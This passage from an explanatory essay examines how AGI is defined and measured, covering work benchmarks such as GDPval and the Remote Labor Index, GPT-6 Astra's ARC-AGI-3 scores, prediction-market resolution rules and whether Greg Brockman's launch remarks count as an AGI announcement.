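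GDPval's coverage is an even bigger limitation. It excludes physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, while total US wages exceed $10 trillion. A model that did all those jobs better than people would therefore cover less than a third of wages. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes a dataset that adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, but that dataset is not a sample weighted by economic output either.

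The second benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, uses projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, developed it with Scale Labs, so some of the same people have worked on both kinds of measure. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from freelancers on Upwork and include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare each AI submission with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

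When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Better models probably account for most of this rise, but not necessarily all of it, because the Center for AI Safety also changed the setup for the mid-2026 tests. It raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second AI agent that criticised the first one's work.

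In late 2025, the best AI systems matched professionals on almost half of the GDPval tasks but on only one in forty of the freelance projects. Both benchmarks contain economically valuable work. The freelance projects take longer on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer, so the kind of work probably matters more than its length. Early agents often produced amateurish images and 3D models, or left files out.

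Checking work against a professional standard also takes skilled people. One freelance project called for a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator with a malformed 3D model. Only someone who opened the 3D model would notice the flaws. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

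The Remote Labor Index couldn't establish that AI outperforms people at "most" work either, because it excludes physical labour and projects that involve direct contact with clients, and covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Its automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $5,000 animation equally. The projects are worth about $144,000 in total, and the cheaper half cost no more than $200 each, so an agent that completed only those would score 50% but earn at most about a sixth of the money. Scale Labs separately reports dollars earned, which is closer to what the Charter's wording suggests.

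Both benchmarks also use a fixed list of present-day tasks, which will become outdated as automation changes what people do for pay. They are still more informative than arguing from the definition's wording alone. In November 2026, the best AI did not yet match freelancers on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though the index leaves out physical work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

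### One model on both kinds of test

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which some people said was AGI when it came out in September 2026, has taken both kinds of test. Its cognitive test was ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, would count a system as AGI if it could learn everything people can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

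Earlier in 2026, models scored close to zero on these games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long conversations. OpenAI had already argued for such settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after an earlier model scored poorly.

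Both numbers are useful, because the standard harness is the same for every company's model and the adapter is closer to how a customer would use Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. By this measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people do.

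Astra scores only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's table. Chollet had warned about machines that are skilled at tasks but can't learn, and Astra's results look more like the reverse, since it figured out unfamiliar games very well but failed about four in five paid projects. This is good evidence that the two kinds of definition can lead to different conclusions about a real system. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a poor reason to think a system meets the Charter definition.

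The gap doesn't show that Astra has general intelligence and merely lacks work experience. ARC Prize says its result is not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Astra's 21% on the freelance projects doesn't show that it falls short of ordinary human intelligence either, because it was compared with professionals there and with members of the public in the games. Most adults would also fail if a client asked them for architectural renderings this week. Many could learn to make them, but the Remote Labor Index doesn't test whether Astra could.

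The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, another benchmark of professional work, lists a pass rate of 42.6% for Astra, twice its score on the freelance projects. Changing the harness moved Astra's score on the cognitive test by 37 points. A better set-up might also raise its 21% on the freelance projects, but that score would have to more than double for Astra to match freelancers on most of them, and none of the projects involves physical labour.

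## Forecasting questions and the September 2026 claim that AGI has arrived

Forecasters have to say in advance what will count as AGI, or nobody can tell afterwards who was right. They usually ask either a capability question or an announcement question. A capability question resolves on what an AI system can do, whatever anyone calls it, while an announcement question resolves on whether a company says it has reached AGI, even if the claim is false.

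The probabilities can differ widely. In late 2025 The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during 2026 at 11% to 15%. They trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Traders on Manifold, a similar site that uses play money, thought AGI was about as likely to arise before 2036 as after it.

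Converting between the chance that OpenAI builds AGI and the chance that it announces AGI requires knowing how readily OpenAI would make the claim. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI builds AGI this year, a 40% chance that it announces AGI if it does, and a 10% chance that it announces AGI if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%. A second trader puts the chance of AGI at only 10% but thinks OpenAI is more likely to claim it in either case, with a 55% chance of an announcement if it builds AGI and 15% if it doesn't, which also gives 19%. Both traders would pay the same price for a contract on the announcement, even though the first thinks AGI is three times as likely.

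The market price on an AGI announcement can also move because the company's reasons for making one have changed, even if the technology hasn't. OpenAI's reasons changed in April 2026, when the AGI clause ended.

### What counts as an announcement

The US futures regulator's entry for Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, CFTC's *Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?* (2024), gives a certification date of 5 January 2024. The contract requires OpenAI to announce by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source used to settle it. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the market in a cryptocurrency wallet, showed prices in early April 2026 of 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Someone who saw only the title and the prices could easily mistake them for a forecast of what OpenAI will build.

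Kalshi also has a question about any company, which has stricter wording rules than the OpenAI question but accepts claims from more companies. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't qualify. The claim can come from any public company, or from any private one that at least two of the listed news organisations have profiled. In early June 2026 traders put the chance of such a claim at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These prices are much higher than the ones for OpenAI, probably in part because a single start-up could settle the question by making the claim for publicity.

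Polymarket's question covers only OpenAI. It resolves Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative" announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created AGI. Official information from OpenAI is the main source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* recorded a price of 14% on 18 May 2026, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) recorded 12% on 3 June.

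ClearMarket, which grades the clarity of market rules, gave this market a C because Polymarket lists more than one source without saying which prevails if they conflict. Orrery rated the same market low-risk. ClearMarket's assessment seems more accurate, since a company could easily say something ambiguous that newspapers then report as a declaration.

The Polymarket price is also weak evidence of what informed people think. Traders had exchanged only about $78,000 on the question by June, and Orrery's May snapshot showed $10 of trading in a day.

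### Questions that use the Charter definition

Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* uses the Charter definition in an option on whether OpenAI will officially announce AGI before 2027. Traders put the probability at 12% in March 2026. The criteria require an authorised representative to claim explicitly that OpenAI has achieved or developed AGI, through a channel such as the company's blog, a press release or a verified account. They also specify that AGI is "according to OpenAI's definition" and quote the Charter.

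If OpenAI wrote on its blog tomorrow that it had achieved AGI, this option would most naturally resolve Yes at once, and nobody would have to check whether OpenAI's systems outperform people at most paid work. The definition would matter only if OpenAI used a different one in its claim, such as its 2023 wording about systems "generally smarter than humans". A strict judge could then decide that OpenAI had announced something else. The judge is an AI model that runs the market, clarifies the criteria when traders ask and resolves the options.

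The same market has options on Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, each under that company's own definition, and all three stood at 10% or 11%. The four definitions differ but the prices were almost identical, so traders were probably thinking about what companies might say and paying little attention to the definitions, though the market was too small to prove much.

An older question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI*, also used the Charter definition, but it counted hints as well as claims. A hint meant an action that OpenAI had reserved for AGI, such as excluding a model from Microsoft's licence. Such an action would have had consequences, so it would have been good evidence of what OpenAI believed. But counting hints also made the question depend on OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. After reports about the two companies' dealings, one trader complained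 that the question could resolve Yes merely because executives wanted to get out of a deal. Others argued over whether a high score by OpenAI's o3 model on an early ARC-AGI test was a hint.

The question's author promised to judge hints personally but then deleted their account, so traders were partly betting on how a moderator would interpret the author's intentions. The price was 33% in January 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that with thousands of markets resolving every month, at least one is likely to depend on an edge case in its rules.

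### How the wording moves the date

The wording of a capability question can also change a forecast by decades. In the best-known example, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

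Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together. The researchers evidently imagined something harder when they thought about whole jobs. The Charter doesn't specify whether its definition refers to tasks or whole jobs, so a forecast based on it could have the same problem.

A more recent survey specifies much of what OpenAI left undefined. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and it is compared with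 professionals as they performed in 2025.

This definition leaves out physical work, which makes it easier to meet than the Charter's. But the institute requires every office occupation, where the Charter requires only "most" work, so a single difficult profession could keep the definition from being met for years.

The median expert on the panel expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute had first asked for the probability of that, and the median answer was 80%. Multiplying this 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median date gives the experts only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and they wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate, since the median answers may come from different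 people.

A footnote in the post gives a second definition of AGI as a commercial system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI is progressing. It also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

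Forecasts for other definitions are often much earlier. Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can, even if it doesn't match the best tenth of any profession. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between Legg and the panel. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is much more than Legg's minimum, but the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. He is probably more optimistic than the panel about how fast AI will improve. In late 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that an AI that can learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, according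 to The Information.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, questions how anyone could score this. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But whoever grades "AGI 2027" will have to choose a definition afterwards, and that choice may determine whether the prediction counts as right.

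### What Brockman said about Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was still talking about AGI in the future tense. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, days after Sam Altman called AGI an irrelevant marketing term.

At the press briefing for the launch, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes a firmer remark he made, as reported by The Washington Post, "I think we're there." Brockman closed the briefing with "Welcome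 to the AGI era."

Someone also asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, which Siegler (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term, as Altman had just said.

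Brockman was even vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it hadn't turned out that way.

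Brockman didn't say which definition he had in mind. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might mean continuous learning, he replied that what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, however its engineers build the memory. That criterion is closer to a cognitive definition than to the Charter's.

Journalists then supplied definitions themselves. Constantin wrote that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is the 2023 wording. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the Charter instead. Someone who read only Constantin's article would have understood Brockman's claim differently from someone who read only Franzen's.

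### Whether his words meet the markets' rules

| Question | What has to happen | Price in spring 2026 | Do Brockman's words qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | 12% (before 2027) | Arguably, but probably not |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% (before 2027) | Probably not |
| Kalshi, any company | A company explicitly states that it has reached AGI | 64% (before 2029) | No |
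| Manifold, OpenAI | An explicit claim through an official channel, under the Charter definition | 12% (before 2027) | No |

The case for Yes is strongest on Polymarket. Brockman is clearly an official representative, he was speaking at OpenAI's own briefing, and "I think we're there" is hard to read as anything but a claim that AGI exists. Credible reporting counts under the rule, and according to the headline of Constantin's article, Brockman says AGI has arrived. But he presented this as a personal belief, told people to judge for themselves, and passed up a chance to make a formal declaration. An announcement normally commits the company, and he seems to have deliberately avoided that.

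The same reasoning applies more strongly to Kalshi's OpenAI contract, which doesn't mention representatives or press reports. In late 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", which was blunter than anything Brockman said. Kalshi's question was still open the following April, which suggests that loose remarks aren't enough to resolve it.

"Welcome to the AGI era" doesn't satisfy Kalshi's any-company rule because it isn't a claim that OpenAI achieved anything. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said later in September that "AGI has arrived", but that doesn't qualify either because he wasn't saying that Nvidia had built it. The Manifold option requires an explicit claim made through an official channel, and the briefing remarks don't meet either requirement.

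A slightly different rule could have produced the opposite result. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* accepted statements from key executives when the model came out, and defined AGI loosely as human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. It resolved No in August 2025. The same question about Astra would have had a good chance of resolving Yes because of Brockman's remarks.

### Whether the launch evidence was about work

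OpenAI showed Astra doing things that people are paid to do. In a video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. Fried also lists a printed circuit board, an animated car transmission and a draft tax return among the examples. These examples, which OpenAI chose, show that Astra can attempt a wide variety of work, but not that it does the work better than a lawyer, an engineer or an accountant.

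The benchmark results are more systematic. Franzen reports that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The test is relevant to the words "highly autonomous" in the Charter, because a system that can operate any program through a screen and keyboard needs less help from people. But Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks, and these scores don't show how it compares with office workers.

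OpenAI also reported 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 96% on graduate-level science questions. Few people could match either score, but very little paid work consists of answering such questions.

Agents' Last Exam came closest to testing paid work. OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% on it, according to AGI Society. That is well above Snorkel AI's figure for version 1.1, but the test covers only selected professional tasks, and Astra did far worse on the Remote Labor Index.

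On 10 September AGI Society responded to Brockman and Huang, noting that neither had given a definition of AGI, a test for it or a threshold of evidence. It then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test, and found that nobody had yet tested Astra on some of the abilities they require.

One of those proposals has a clear pass mark. Before anyone announced that AGI had arrived, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to the list again when he replied to Huang. Ten tasks can't establish that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work either.
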